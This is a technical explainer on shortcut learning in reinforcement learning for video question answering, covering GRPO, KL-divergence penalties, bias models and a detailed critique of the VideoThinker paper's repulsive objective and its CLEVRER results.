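# Training Against a Known Shortcut with a Bias Model and a Repulsive Objective

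## Shortcuts, policies and the two-stage recipe

Shortcut learning happens when a model learns an easy rule that fits most of its training examples instead of the skill its trainers wanted. In one family of remedies, researchers first deliberately obtain a model that follows the easy rule. They then train the model they intend to use, rewarding it both for right answers and for differing from the first model.

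*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem. It contains 20,000 five-second computer-generated videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop, with machine-written questions. About 37,000 of the questions are counterfactual: they concern what would happen if, for example, an object were absent. One sample question is "Without the gray object, which event will happen?", and one of its options is "The cube collides with the red object." If nothing in the video touches the grey object, removing it changes nothing, and the right answer is what did happen. A model can then answer correctly by describing the video and ignoring the words "Without the gray object".

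Such questions are the majority. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020), which introduced a video question-answering model called Aloe, reports that about 47% of the counterfactual questions ask about removing an object that hit nothing. About 45% of the rest can be answered correctly by simply describing the video. Roughly 71% (0.47 + 0.53 × 0.45) therefore need no counterfactual reasoning. Aloe scored 75% on all the counterfactual questions and 59.8% on those that a description of the video gets wrong. The lower score is still well above chance, so the model had learned some counterfactual reasoning, but the overall score overstated how much.

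A *shortcut* is a feature or rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but is not the skill the trainers are trying to teach. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example *bias-aligned* if the shortcut gives the right answer on it, and *bias-conflicting* if the shortcut gives a wrong one. "Bias" here means that the data are skewed so that the shortcut feature almost determines the label. The grey-object question is bias-aligned. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a bias-conflicting example with a video in which a green cube keeps a yellow cylinder from reaching a metal sphere. Without the cube, the cylinder and sphere would collide, but the video never shows that collision.

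Ordinary testing, on data from the same source as the training data, does not catch a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons on pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when location no longer indicated the shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels were each enough to classify the training pictures, so a test with the same layout could not show which one the network used.

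A shortcut counts as *known* when someone can name it and sort examples by it. Naming it is usually easier. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) gives the example of image classifiers that recognise frogs by the swamp behind them. Anyone can name that shortcut, but sorting the pictures may mean labelling every background by hand. CLEVRER is unusually easy to sort because the simulator recorded every collision. Wu and colleagues could therefore use a program that takes the event in an answer option, reverses it if the question contains a "not", and looks it up in the record. If the record contains it, they treat the shortcut as sufficient. The Aloe paper notes that working out whether describing what happened is enough to answer a given counterfactual question itself takes counterfactual reasoning. A simulator's records offer a way around this problem, but most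 datasets have no such records.

### Policies, rewards and GRPO

A *policy* is a model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The usual notation is π(y | x), where x is the prompt (here a video and a question) and y is the response, which for a reasoning model includes the written working as well as the final answer. In reinforcement learning the policy produces responses, each response gets a numerical score called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The simplest reward depends on the final answer alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

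$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\}$$

which is 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 otherwise.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines what it means for a robot policy to follow a shortcut. The paper splits an observation into a core feature u, such as the shape and position of the object to pick up, and a shortcut feature v, such as a background texture that always appeared with that object in training. A policy that doesn't follow the shortcut satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), which means that the distribution over actions a stays the same if the background changes but the object doesn't.

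Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used it to train a language model on mathematics problems. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with that network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. One round goes like this:

1. Sample a group of G responses to one prompt from the current policy, and keep a copy of that policy as the "old" one. (*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.)
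2. Score each response, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Standardise the scores. Subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation; the result is each response's *advantage*, Â.
4. Raise the probability of responses with positive advantage and lower that of responses with negative advantage, with a limit, called clipping, on how far one update can profitably go.
5. Subtract a penalty for straying from a *reference model*, a frozen model that is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began.

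As a formula, the algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, t indexes the tokens (word fragments) of response yᵢ, ρ is the probability of a token under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and β is the weight of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) explains that clipping works differently for good and bad responses. If ε is 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a token in a good response stops improving the objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, and lowering the probability of a token in a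 bad response stops improving it once the probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value.

Suppose a group of four responses to the grey-object question includes two that only describe the video but pick the right option, one that works out the physics correctly, and one that tries the physics, makes a mistake and picks the wrong option. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with mean 0.75 and standard deviation √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ +0.577, and the wrong one has (0 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ −1.732. (Mroueh's general formula gives the same numbers. If a share p of answers is right, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one.) Training therefore encourages each description as strongly as the correct physics, and discourages the failed attempt at physics three times as strongly.

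### KL divergence

The penalty in the last step uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided, because the average runs over outcomes as P produces them. Suppose there are only two ways to respond, "describe the video" and "work it out". Let the bias model describe 99% of the time, and let the primary model, the one people will actually use, split its responses evenly. With natural logarithms and the primary model first,

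0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61.

With the bias model first,

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64.

For the same two models, one order gives about two and a half times the distance of the other. The largest contribution to the first sum comes from "work it out", which the primary model does half the time and the bias model almost never does. That response contributes little to the second sum.

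A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so in practice the KL term is estimated from sampled tokens. *DeepSeekMath* uses π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1 at each token, which is never negative. Some later variants omit the penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it for simplicity and to avoid keeping a reference model in memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

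### Why a reward for right answers leaves the shortcut in place

The four-response example shows the main reason, which is that a right answer earns 1 however the policy reached it. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model answering a question about two pairs of magnets chose the correct option after misreading two south poles facing each other as a north pole facing a south. A reward based on the final answer would have reinforced the misreading along with the correct choice. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) argues that multiple-choice questions make such accidents more common, because there are few possible answers and weak wrong options are easy to eliminate without much understanding.

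The effect also appears in aggregate scores. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO and a correctness reward, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. They then had another model read each response and discount right answers that the written reasoning did not support. The stricter score rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%, so almost all of the gain came from right answers with unsupportive reasoning. Reasoning that contradicts the answer is related to shortcut learning but is a different fault, and the stricter score depends on the judging model. Even so, a correctness reward misses both faults because it checks only the answer.

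*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), however, argues that rewarding right answers tends to favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches them more often than unsound reasoning does. That seems correct, but the paper also allows for biases that happen to produce the right answer, and these are normal in a dataset with a strong shortcut. By the count above, describing the video gives the right answer to about 71% of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions. A policy that gets 60% right by attempting the physics would earn more reward by describing the video instead.

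Standardising rewards within each group makes a shortcut harder to correct once the policy has learned it. If the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A policy that always takes the shortcut gets every response right on bias-aligned questions and every response wrong on bias-conflicting ones, so the rewards can't correct it until it samples a response that doesn't take the shortcut.

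### The recipe, and three uses for a bias model

The two-stage recipe supplies a push from outside. Stage one obtains the *bias model*, π_bias, a model that follows the shortcut. One can train it on bias-aligned examples only, or deprive it of the input that the real skill requires, for instance by hiding the picture that a question is about. Stage two freezes it and trains the primary model π_θ to maximise

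$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]+\beta\, D(\pi_\theta,\pi_{bias}),\qquad \beta>0$$

where D is some measure of distance, often a KL divergence. In ordinary GRPO the KL term has a minus sign and keeps the policy near a reference model. Here the sign is a plus and the other model is one to get away from. Wu and colleagues made exactly that swap inside GRPO to build VideoThinker, a small video model. Both terms have to be there, since a policy could get very far from the bias model by producing nonsense. And on a bias-aligned example the bias model's answer is correct, so the useful kind of distance lies in the working and not in the final answer.

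Pushing the policy's probabilities away like this is the most direct use of a bias model, but researchers have two others. First, they can use its responses as negative examples, pairing each with a better response and training the primary model to prefer the better one. The bias model then only supplies data, and the training objective has no term for distance from it.

Another option is to train the primary model and a bias model to make a joint prediction, then discard the bias model and use the primary model alone. Where the shortcut already gives the right answer, the bias model's contribution leaves the primary model little to learn, so most of the primary model's training signal comes from examples the shortcut gets wrong. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) trains classifiers with this kind of ensemble, against shortcuts that people had identified beforehand. Nam and colleagues use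 a loosely related method in which the biased classifier never contributes to the prediction, and its errors only determine which training examples get extra weight.

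## VideoThinker: a video model pushed away from a shortcut model

GRPO has worked well on mathematics and on large vision-language models, but earlier studies found that it did surprisingly little for video models with about three billion parameters. Wu and colleagues, who want models small enough for devices with little computing power, suspected the training data. In a paper at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, they offered a diagnosis, proposed a remedy called VideoThinker and tested its parts. VideoThinker beat GRPO on all six of their benchmarks, though it is less clear that it did so for the reason they give.

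### The diagnosis

Wu and colleagues call a counterfactual question *observational* if describing the video is enough to answer it, and *inferential* if removing the object changes what happens. Observational questions are therefore bias-aligned and inferential ones bias-conflicting. They count 13,674 of CLEVRER's 18,473 counterfactual training questions (74.0%) as observational, close to the 71% implied by the Aloe paper's figures.

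In their supplement, Wu and colleagues print one question of each type along with the simulator's record of collisions. The observational question is "If the rubber object is removed, what will not happen?" The record lists two collisions. A blue metal sphere collides with a red metal cube, and the cube later collides with a blue metal cylinder. The rubber object touches nothing, and the sphere and the blue cylinder never collide, so the right option is "The sphere and the blue cylinder collide".

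The inferential question, "Which of the following will happen if the cube is removed?", is about the video in which a green cube keeps a yellow cylinder from hitting a metal sphere. The record lists three collisions: a purple sphere hits the cylinder, the cylinder hits the cube, and the cube hits the metal sphere. The right option is that the cylinder hits the metal sphere, and the wrong one is that the purple sphere hits the metal sphere.

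The sorting program checks each option against the record. In the rubber-object question, the word "not" makes the program reverse the right option to "the sphere and the blue cylinder do not collide". The record lists no collision between the two, so the option counts as observational. The supplement's commentary describes this collision as visible in the video, but that must be a slip, since the record printed with it doesn't list one. In the cube question, the program looks for a collision between the cylinder and the metal sphere, finds none, and labels the option inferential.

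The published pseudocode mishandles wrong options, though. The record doesn't contain a collision between the purple sphere and the metal sphere either, so the pseudocode would label that option inferential too. Wu and colleagues call it observational, which makes more sense, because anyone watching the video can see that the two never touch and reject the option. A rule that fits their examples would label an option observational whenever the record and the answer key agree about it.

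Wu and colleagues' counts suggest that they used something like this rule in practice. Their test questions have about 12,700 options. Roughly 8,800 of these are wrong answers, and presumably most describe things that are false both in the video and after the removal. The pseudocode would label every such option inferential, but they count only 1,224 inferential options.

For the diagnostic experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, with ordinary GRPO on 1,000 counterfactual questions of both types. They used groups of eight responses and a KL weight of 0.05. They tested the models on the 3,945 validation questions with a single right answer and scored each option separately, which gave 11,524 observational options and 1,224 inferential ones. (The main paper calls these questions, but according to the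 supplement they are options.) The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on inferential options fell from 73.9% to 63.1%, while its accuracy on observational options held steady or rose. They conclude that GRPO made the model unlearn reasoning it already had.

A fall of 10.8 points over 1,224 options is too large for the choice of test questions to explain, since that would typically move the difference by about two points. But Wu and colleagues report only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

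Some of the fall may also come from the scoring and have nothing to do with reasoning. The untrained 3B model got only 44.7% of these single-answer questions right, so its 73.9% on the options that need real reasoning looks oddly high. Part of the explanation is probably that a model choosing one option out of three or four gets credit for every wrong option it doesn't choose. The supplement doesn't explain how Wu and colleagues scored missing or unreadable answers. If they counted these as choosing no option, the untrained model would have gained credit on wrong options by failing to answer, and would have lost some of that credit as it learned to answer.

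### Training the bias model

The bias model starts from the same 3B model. Wu and colleagues select observational questions and delete the counterfactual condition from each one, so that "Which event will happen if the cylinder is removed?" becomes "Which event will happen?" They draw 500 of these at random and train the model on them for 500 steps with GRPO. They leave out the KL penalty, which would hold the model near its starting point, so that it learns the biased behaviour faster. This stage takes about four and a half hours on one graphics card.

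They drew from a pool of 12,191 questions, or 66% of the training set, although the main paper counts 13,674 as observational. They don't explain the difference of 1,483. Since their program labels options, they may have converted option labels into question labels in two different ways, for instance by requiring every right option to match the video in one case and at least one in the other. This is a guess, but the discrepancy has little bearing on the results because they used only 500 of the questions.

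Deleting the condition matters more. "Which event will happen?" is an ordinary question that can be answered correctly by describing the video. It has no premise for the model to ignore, although Wu and colleagues write that the change forces the model to ignore the premise. The bias model therefore practises recognising collisions, but not disregarding the words "if the cylinder is removed". Keeping the original wording of the observational questions would have given it that practice.

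In the second stage, the bias model assigns probabilities to responses to full questions, including the condition. It might describe the video, as intended, or handle the condition much as the untrained model did. A simple test would be to score the bias model on observational and inferential options separately. If it follows the shortcut, it should do very well on the observational options and badly on the inferential ones, but Wu and colleagues report neither score.

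### The CDPO objective

Wu and colleagues call the second stage Causal Debiasing Policy Optimization, or CDPO. In the same notation as the GRPO formula, the primary model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)+\beta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{bias})\Big)\right]$$

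As in the general recipe, the objective differs from GRPO only in its last term, which has the opposite sign and refers to a different model. This term can grow without limit because the bias model's probability for a response can be arbitrarily close to zero. Because the primary model comes first in the divergence, responses that are very unlikely under the bias model count the most.

The swap also removes GRPO's penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, so only the reward and the clipping protect the model's fluency and general knowledge.

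For this stage, Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from the original counterfactual training set, with their conditions intact, and trained for 500 steps with groups of eight responses. One part of the reward is for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. The other is for accuracy and allows partial credit. If a question has two right options, a response that names only one of them earns half the accuracy reward, but a response that names one right and one wrong option earns none. Training took about six hours on two graphics cards.

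The main paper gives the repulsion weight β as 0.01, but the supplement gives it as 0.001. In the paper's comparison of weights, 0.01 produces the headline result of 79.1% on CLEVRER, while 0.001 produces 72.8%. The supplement's value is probably a mistake, so anyone trying to reproduce the headline result from the supplement alone would probably use the wrong weight.

### One question of each type, followed through both stages

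The program labels the rubber-object question observational, so it can enter the bias model's training set, where it becomes something like "What will not happen?" The bias model learns to list the collisions shown in the video and pick the pair of objects that never touches.

In the second stage, the primary model gets the full question and produces eight responses. Suppose it lists the collisions in four, reasons through the effect of removing the rubber object in the other four, and picks the right option in all eight. The rewards are equal, so they don't affect the update, though the repulsive term still does. If the bias model tends to list collisions, the term shifts probability towards reasoning through the removal, which is what Wu and colleagues want. But the bias model also picks the right option, so the same term makes that option a little less likely. This can continue until wrong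 answers appear in the group and the reward starts to counteract it.

The cube question isn't in the bias model's training set, because the right answer describes a collision that doesn't happen in the video. In the second stage, a model that only describes the video has to guess, since neither option appears in it. A response that works out the cylinder's path earns the reward. It also differs from a description of the video, so here the reward and the repulsive term both favour it.

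Now suppose all eight responses to the cube question describe the video and guess wrong. Their rewards are equal, so GRPO gets no learning signal from the group. Repulsion still provides one, which is the best argument for adding it, but this signal only pushes responses away from the bias model. A response can be far from the bias model because it reasons about the physics, uses unusual words, or reports collisions that never happened. The objective favours reasoning about the physics only when some sampled response gets the answer right and the reward can distinguish it from the others.

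### The causal diagram

Wu and colleagues justify CDPO with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has four variables: the query Q (the video and question together), the observation O (a description of what happened), the thinking T (real reasoning about the counterfactual) and the answer A. Q influences A through two routes, the shortcut Q → O → A and proper reasoning Q → T → A.

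Because Q affects both T and O, thinking and answers can go together without one causing the other. Someone who wants to know how much T itself affects A has to deal with the *backdoor path* T ← Q → O → A, so called because it enters T through an arrow pointing into it. The standard correction, *backdoor adjustment*, averages over the variable that carries the unwanted association. Wu and colleagues write it as

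$$P(A\mid do(T=t),Q=q)=\int P(A\mid T=t,O=o,Q=q)\,P(O=o\mid Q=q)\,do$$

where do(T = t) means setting the thinking to t from outside instead of waiting for it to occur. They call the integral intractable, because O is a high-dimensional quantity inside the model and its distribution is hard to model. They then present CDPO as an approximation to it.

The formula already holds the query fixed, though, and that alone blocks the backdoor path. Once Q is fixed, nothing in the diagram links T and O except their shared effect on A, so P(o | q) equals P(o | t, q). If one puts that into the integral, it collapses:

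$$\int P(A\mid t,o,q)\,P(o\mid t,q)\,do=P(A\mid t,q)$$

The right-hand side is the plain association between thinking and answer for one query, so under the paper's own diagram, no confounding remains to adjust for within a single query.

Backdoor adjustment also wouldn't remove the shortcut, which is the arrow from O to A. It averages over O but leaves that arrow in place. Removing the arrow would take a different operation, one that makes the answer depend on the description of the video only through proper reasoning.

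CDPO's objective contains no average over descriptions, no estimate of how likely each description is, and no variable that represents thinking. Being far from the bias model also doesn't guarantee that a policy is independent of the shortcut. A policy that always chose the option the video contradicts would be very far from a model that describes the video, but it would depend on the description just as much.

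Wu and colleagues give no derivation that connects the two objectives. They list as a limitation that CDPO puts computational efficiency ahead of theoretical exactness, but this understates the gap. The diagram helps picture what may be going wrong in training, but the case for CDPO has to rest on the experiments.

### Results on six benchmarks

Wu and colleagues call the finished model VideoThinker-R1. They compare it with Qwen2.5-VL-3B without further training, the same model after GRPO on 1,000 questions, and VideoRFT-3B, a model of the same size trained on 110,000 examples through supervised training and reinforcement learning. The reasoning benchmarks are CLEVRER, MMVU (expert-level questions from many disciplines) and Video-Holmes. MVBench, TempCompass and VideoMME test general video understanding. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

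| Benchmark | Untrained base | GRPO | VideoRFT-3B | VideoThinker-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER counterfactuals | 44.7 | 64.9 | 59.3 | 79.1 |
| MMVU | 52.8 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Video-Holmes | 32.5 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 34.3 |
| MVBench | 49.6 | 54.9 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| TempCompass | 30.0 | 41.4 | 61.0 | 63.5 |
| VideoMME | 52.0 | 50.3 | 45.4 | 52.4 |

VideoThinker-R1 outperforms GRPO by 14.2 points on CLEVRER and by 2.0 to 22.1 points on the five benchmarks unrelated to CLEVRER's simulated collisions.

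Some of these leads are smaller when measured against the untrained model. Wu and colleagues report in the abstract that VideoThinker-R1 beats VideoRFT-3B by seven points on VideoMME. But VideoRFT-3B scores 6.6 points below the untrained model there, and VideoThinker-R1 scores 0.4 points above it. VideoThinker-R1's training avoided some damage that VideoRFT's training apparently did, but it hardly improved the model on this benchmark. VideoMME also accounts for more than half of the 3.2-point average gain over VideoRFT-3B claimed in the abstract. That average matches the mean over four benchmarks, excluding CLEVRER and Video-Holmes.

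By contrast, the gain on TempCompass, a test of temporal understanding, looks too big. After training on 1,000 questions about simulated collisions, VideoThinker-R1 scores 33.5 points more than the untrained model. GRPO on the same kind of data gives a gain of 11.4 points. The untrained model may have given many correct answers, but not where the scoring program looked. Training would fix that, since part of the reward is for putting the answer in the right place. On VideoMME the untrained model does as well as the trained ones, so a format problem, if there was one, didn't affect every benchmark equally.

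Wu and colleagues don't report how often any model's answers were missing or unreadable, so a reader can't separate learning to reason from learning to fill in the answer box. This makes the untrained model's scores of 30.0% on TempCompass and 44.7% on CLEVRER doubtful baselines. The comparison with GRPO is safer because both models trained for the required format, though one may have learned it better than the other. MMVU and Video-Holmes, where the untrained model and the GRPO model score within a point of each other, are probably the best benchmarks for detecting a benefit. VideoThinker-R1 beats the untrained model by 4.0 points on MMVU and 1.8 on Video-Holmes.

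The abstract also compares VideoThinker-R1 with Video-UTR-7B, which has more than twice as many parameters. VideoThinker-R1 scores 2.1 points higher on MVBench and 3.8 higher on TempCompass, but 0.2 lower on VideoMME. These results support a claim about efficiency, but they don't show whether repulsion caused the improvement, because the two models differ in almost everything.

### Controls on the bias model, the sign and the weight

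In the paper's most informative experiments, run on CLEVRER and MMVU, Wu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time.

| Variant | CLEVRER | MMVU |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.9 | 52.0 |
| Repulsion from the untrained base model | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Repulsion from VideoRFT-3B | 75.4 | 53.1 |
| Attraction to the bias model | 74.3 | 52.6 |
| Repulsion from the bias model, weight 0.001 | 72.8 | 55.5 |
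| Repulsion from the bias model, weight 0.01 | 79.1 | 56.8 |
| Repulsion from the bias model, weight 0.1 | 62.2 | 58.4 |

Pushing the policy away from VideoRFT-3B, which was not deliberately trained to follow the shortcut, brings CLEVRER accuracy to 75.4%. This is a gain of 10.5 points over GRPO, compared with 14.2 for the full method. If VideoThinker works by pushing the policy away from the shortcut, using a different model should give a much smaller gain. However, VideoRFT-3B may have learned the shortcut on its own, since it answers only 59.3% of these questions correctly.

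That reply doesn't help with the attraction result, for which Wu and colleagues restored the minus sign so that training pulled the primary model towards the bias model. By their account, this should have strengthened the shortcut, but CLEVRER accuracy reached 74.3%, 9.4 points above GRPO. About two-thirds of the in-domain gain therefore appears even when the policy moves in the supposedly harmful direction. Wu and colleagues say attraction fails to generalise, citing its lack of improvement on MMVU, but they don't comment on the CLEVRER figure.

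One possible explanation is that a primary model that stays close to the bias model inherits some of its skill at recognising collisions. The bias model had practised this on CLEVRER videos, and every CLEVRER question needs it. Another is that GRPO's KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the untrained model, was limiting the policy's improvement, and that replacing it with almost anything else helps. GRPO in the diagnostic experiment had a KL weight of 0.05, five times the weight in CDPO. If the GRPO baseline in the main comparison also used 0.05, it was constrained much more strongly than the variants that outperformed it.

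The obvious control is a primary model trained with no KL term. Wu and colleagues trained their bias model this way but don't report such a primary model. Their closest run, which reaches 72.8%, gives the repulsive term a weight of 0.001, so the term should matter little. This fits the idea that most of the gain comes from removing the restraint. The variant repelled from the untrained model fits less well, since it also has no restraint but scores only 63.3%. Wu and colleagues say this variant collapsed, but its scores don't look like a collapse. They are within two points of GRPO's on both benchmarks and 18.6 points above the untrained model's on CLEVRER.

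The MMVU results fit their account better. The three runs with repulsion from the bias model score 55.5%, 56.8% and 58.4%, rising with the weight. The untrained model scores 52.8%, and no other variant scores more than half a point above that. If the gain came only from dropping GRPO's restraint, repulsion from VideoRFT-3B should have produced it too. So on MMVU both the choice of bias model and the direction of the push seem to matter, as Wu and colleagues predicted.

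It is less clear what the model learned that helps on MMVU. At weight 0.1 it has its best MMVU score and its worst CLEVRER score, 2.7 points below GRPO. If training on CLEVRER had taught counterfactual reasoning that carried over to MMVU, the two scores should rise and fall together. Wu and colleagues suggest that strong repulsion makes the model unlearn basic collision knowledge along with the shortcut but leaves its general reasoning intact. That could be right. Another possibility is that repulsion from a model trained on short descriptive questions changes the style of the responses, perhaps by making them longer or more careful, and that this style happens to suit MMVU. Response lengths, or a sample of the written reasoning at each weight, would help distinguish these explanations.

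Wu and colleagues also say that MMVU accuracy varies little across the weights. It varies by 2.9 points, while the method's advantage over GRPO on MMVU is 4.8 points.

They report no repeated runs for any of these variants. Reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples can give noticeably different models from different random seeds, and several of the comparisons depend on gaps of one to four points. They also chose the weight of 0.01 because it gave the best CLEVRER score, apparently on the same validation questions from which they report 79.1%. Reporting the best score of three runs tends to overstate a method's performance, especially when the scores vary as widely as they do here, from 62.2% to 79.1%.

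### Inferential accuracy after CDPO

The paper begins by reporting that inferential accuracy fell from 73.9% to 63.1%. The natural test of the remedy is whether it restores that accuracy, but Wu and colleagues don't report VideoThinker-R1's inferential accuracy. They report its accuracy on whole CLEVRER questions, where fewer than one in ten options are inferential.

The paper's other figures show that the 14.2-point gain can't all come from better inference. GRPO got 36.9% of the 1,224 inferential options wrong, or about 452. VideoThinker-R1 answered about 560 more of the 3,945 test questions correctly than GRPO did. Even if it had corrected all 452 errors, each in a different question, at least 108 of the extra right answers would be on questions where GRPO had gone wrong only about observational options. The true number is probably much higher, since no method is likely to fix every error.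 This calculation assumes that the GRPO model was the same or much the same in both experiments, and that an option counted as wrong whenever the model's choice was wrong about it.

So VideoThinker-R1 got better at questions that a description of the video can answer. This improvement is useful but odd, because training pushed the model away from describing videos. Better perception of collisions or more reliable formatting would explain it, and either would also explain why attraction to the bias model helped.

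Wu and colleagues show a handful of responses that they chose. In a CLEVRER example, the baseline writes a plausible rationale and then gives an answer that contradicts it, while VideoThinker-R1 identifies a brown sphere as the relevant object and answers correctly. The baseline's contradiction may not come from a shortcut. In an MMVU question about a game, the baseline relies on two scores being identical, while VideoThinker-R1 applies the rules.

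The missing measurement would take little work. Wu, Zhang and colleagues have released the trained model, *VideoThinker-R1-3B*, under an open licence, and they already used CLEVRER's collision records to sort the options. Someone could run the model on the 1,224 inferential options and compare the result with 63.1% and 73.9%.

### Other training data and a larger model

Wu and colleagues also trained on Perception Test, a video question set, to check that the method doesn't depend on a dataset full of counterfactuals. They classify only 1.9% of Perception Test's problems as inferential. VideoThinker averaged 52.3%, against 50.3% for GRPO and 50.8% for VideoRFT-3B. The researchers take this to mean that the method teaches a general ability to isolate and suppress misleading signals.

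The 50.8% for VideoRFT-3B is exactly the mean of its scores on the five benchmarks other than CLEVRER, so the averages probably cover those five. On the same five, the untrained model averages 43.4%, and the models trained on CLEVRER average 46.2% for GRPO and 53.6% for VideoThinker-R1. If this reading is right, changing the training data raised GRPO by 4.1 points and lowered VideoThinker by 1.3, shrinking the gap between them from 7.4 points to 2.0.

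One would expect a smaller gap if repulsion mainly protects a model from a skewed dataset and the new dataset does less harm. But the remaining 2.0 points are hard to attribute to counterfactual reasoning. Observation is enough to answer 98% of the training problems, so pushing the model away from describing the video should help little or even do harm. Wu and colleagues don't say whether they reused the CLEVRER bias model for this run or trained a new one. As with the other results, they report no repeated runs, and two points may be within the ordinary variation between runs.

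Wu and colleagues compare the 7B version of VideoThinker with two other trained models of that size. It scores 65.0% on MVBench, against 63.8% for Video-R1-7B and 62.1% for VideoRFT-7B. On TempCompass it scores 73.7%, level with VideoRFT-7B and half a point above Video-R1-7B. The comparison doesn't include the untrained 7B model or GRPO at that size, so it can't show what repulsion added. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to shortcuts being mainly a problem for models of limited capacity. They list the focus on a 3B model among their limitations and call for a fuller study of how the bias and the remedy change with scale.

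The VideoThinker paper also acknowledges that the method was validated mainly on video question answering that fits its causal assumptions, and that its value for less structured tasks such as captioning remains open. Captioning would be a hard case for this particular bias model because a good caption describes what happened in the video, and the second stage trains the primary model to move away from a model trained to do that.

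## What the repulsive term does to a policy

GRPO's KL term normally holds the policy near a reference model, so there is one best compromise between reward and closeness to that model. Changing the term's sign pushes the policy away from a model instead, and no such compromise exists. The result of training then depends more than in ordinary GRPO on details such as how the code estimates the divergence.

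The published analyses cited below assume attraction. The results for repulsion extend their algebra and do not appear in those analyses or in the VideoThinker paper. The repulsion results assume a policy that can represent any probability distribution, which a real network can't.

### The best policy under attraction

For a single prompt, ordinary training with attraction of weight b looks for the policy π that maximises

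$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)]-b\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})$$

The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{R(y)/b}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a standard result, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, and Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, both state. To check it, rewrite the objective as b log Z − b D_KL(π‖π\*). The first part is fixed and the second is never positive, so the best one can do is make π equal π\*.

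This formula multiplies the odds of a right answer against a wrong one by e^(1/b), but it leaves the odds between two right answers as they were in the reference model. If the reference model reaches the right option three times as often by describing the video as by working out the physics, the best policy does too. The repulsive term is meant to change that ratio, since reward and attraction together can't.

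### Repulsion on its own

With the sign changed and the bias model in place of the reference, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)]+b\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{bias})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(y)-b\log\pi_{bias}(y)\big]-b\,H(\pi)$$

Here H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The first part of the objective is an average over responses of the reward plus a bonus, which is larger the lower the response's probability under the bias model. This average is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring response. The second part is a penalty on entropy, so both parts favour a policy that always gives the same response. The objective is *convex*, meaning that a blend of two policies never scores more than the corresponding average of their scores. A convex function of a probability distribution reaches its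 maximum at a corner, where one response has all the probability.

Flipping the sign of b in the attraction formula gives a policy proportional to π_bias(y)e^(−R(y)/b), which imitates the bias model and shifts probability toward wrong answers. The objective equals b times the KL distance from this policy, plus a constant, so this is the worst policy under the objective.

The objective also has no upper bound in principle. Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so the bonus for each response is finite but can be very large.

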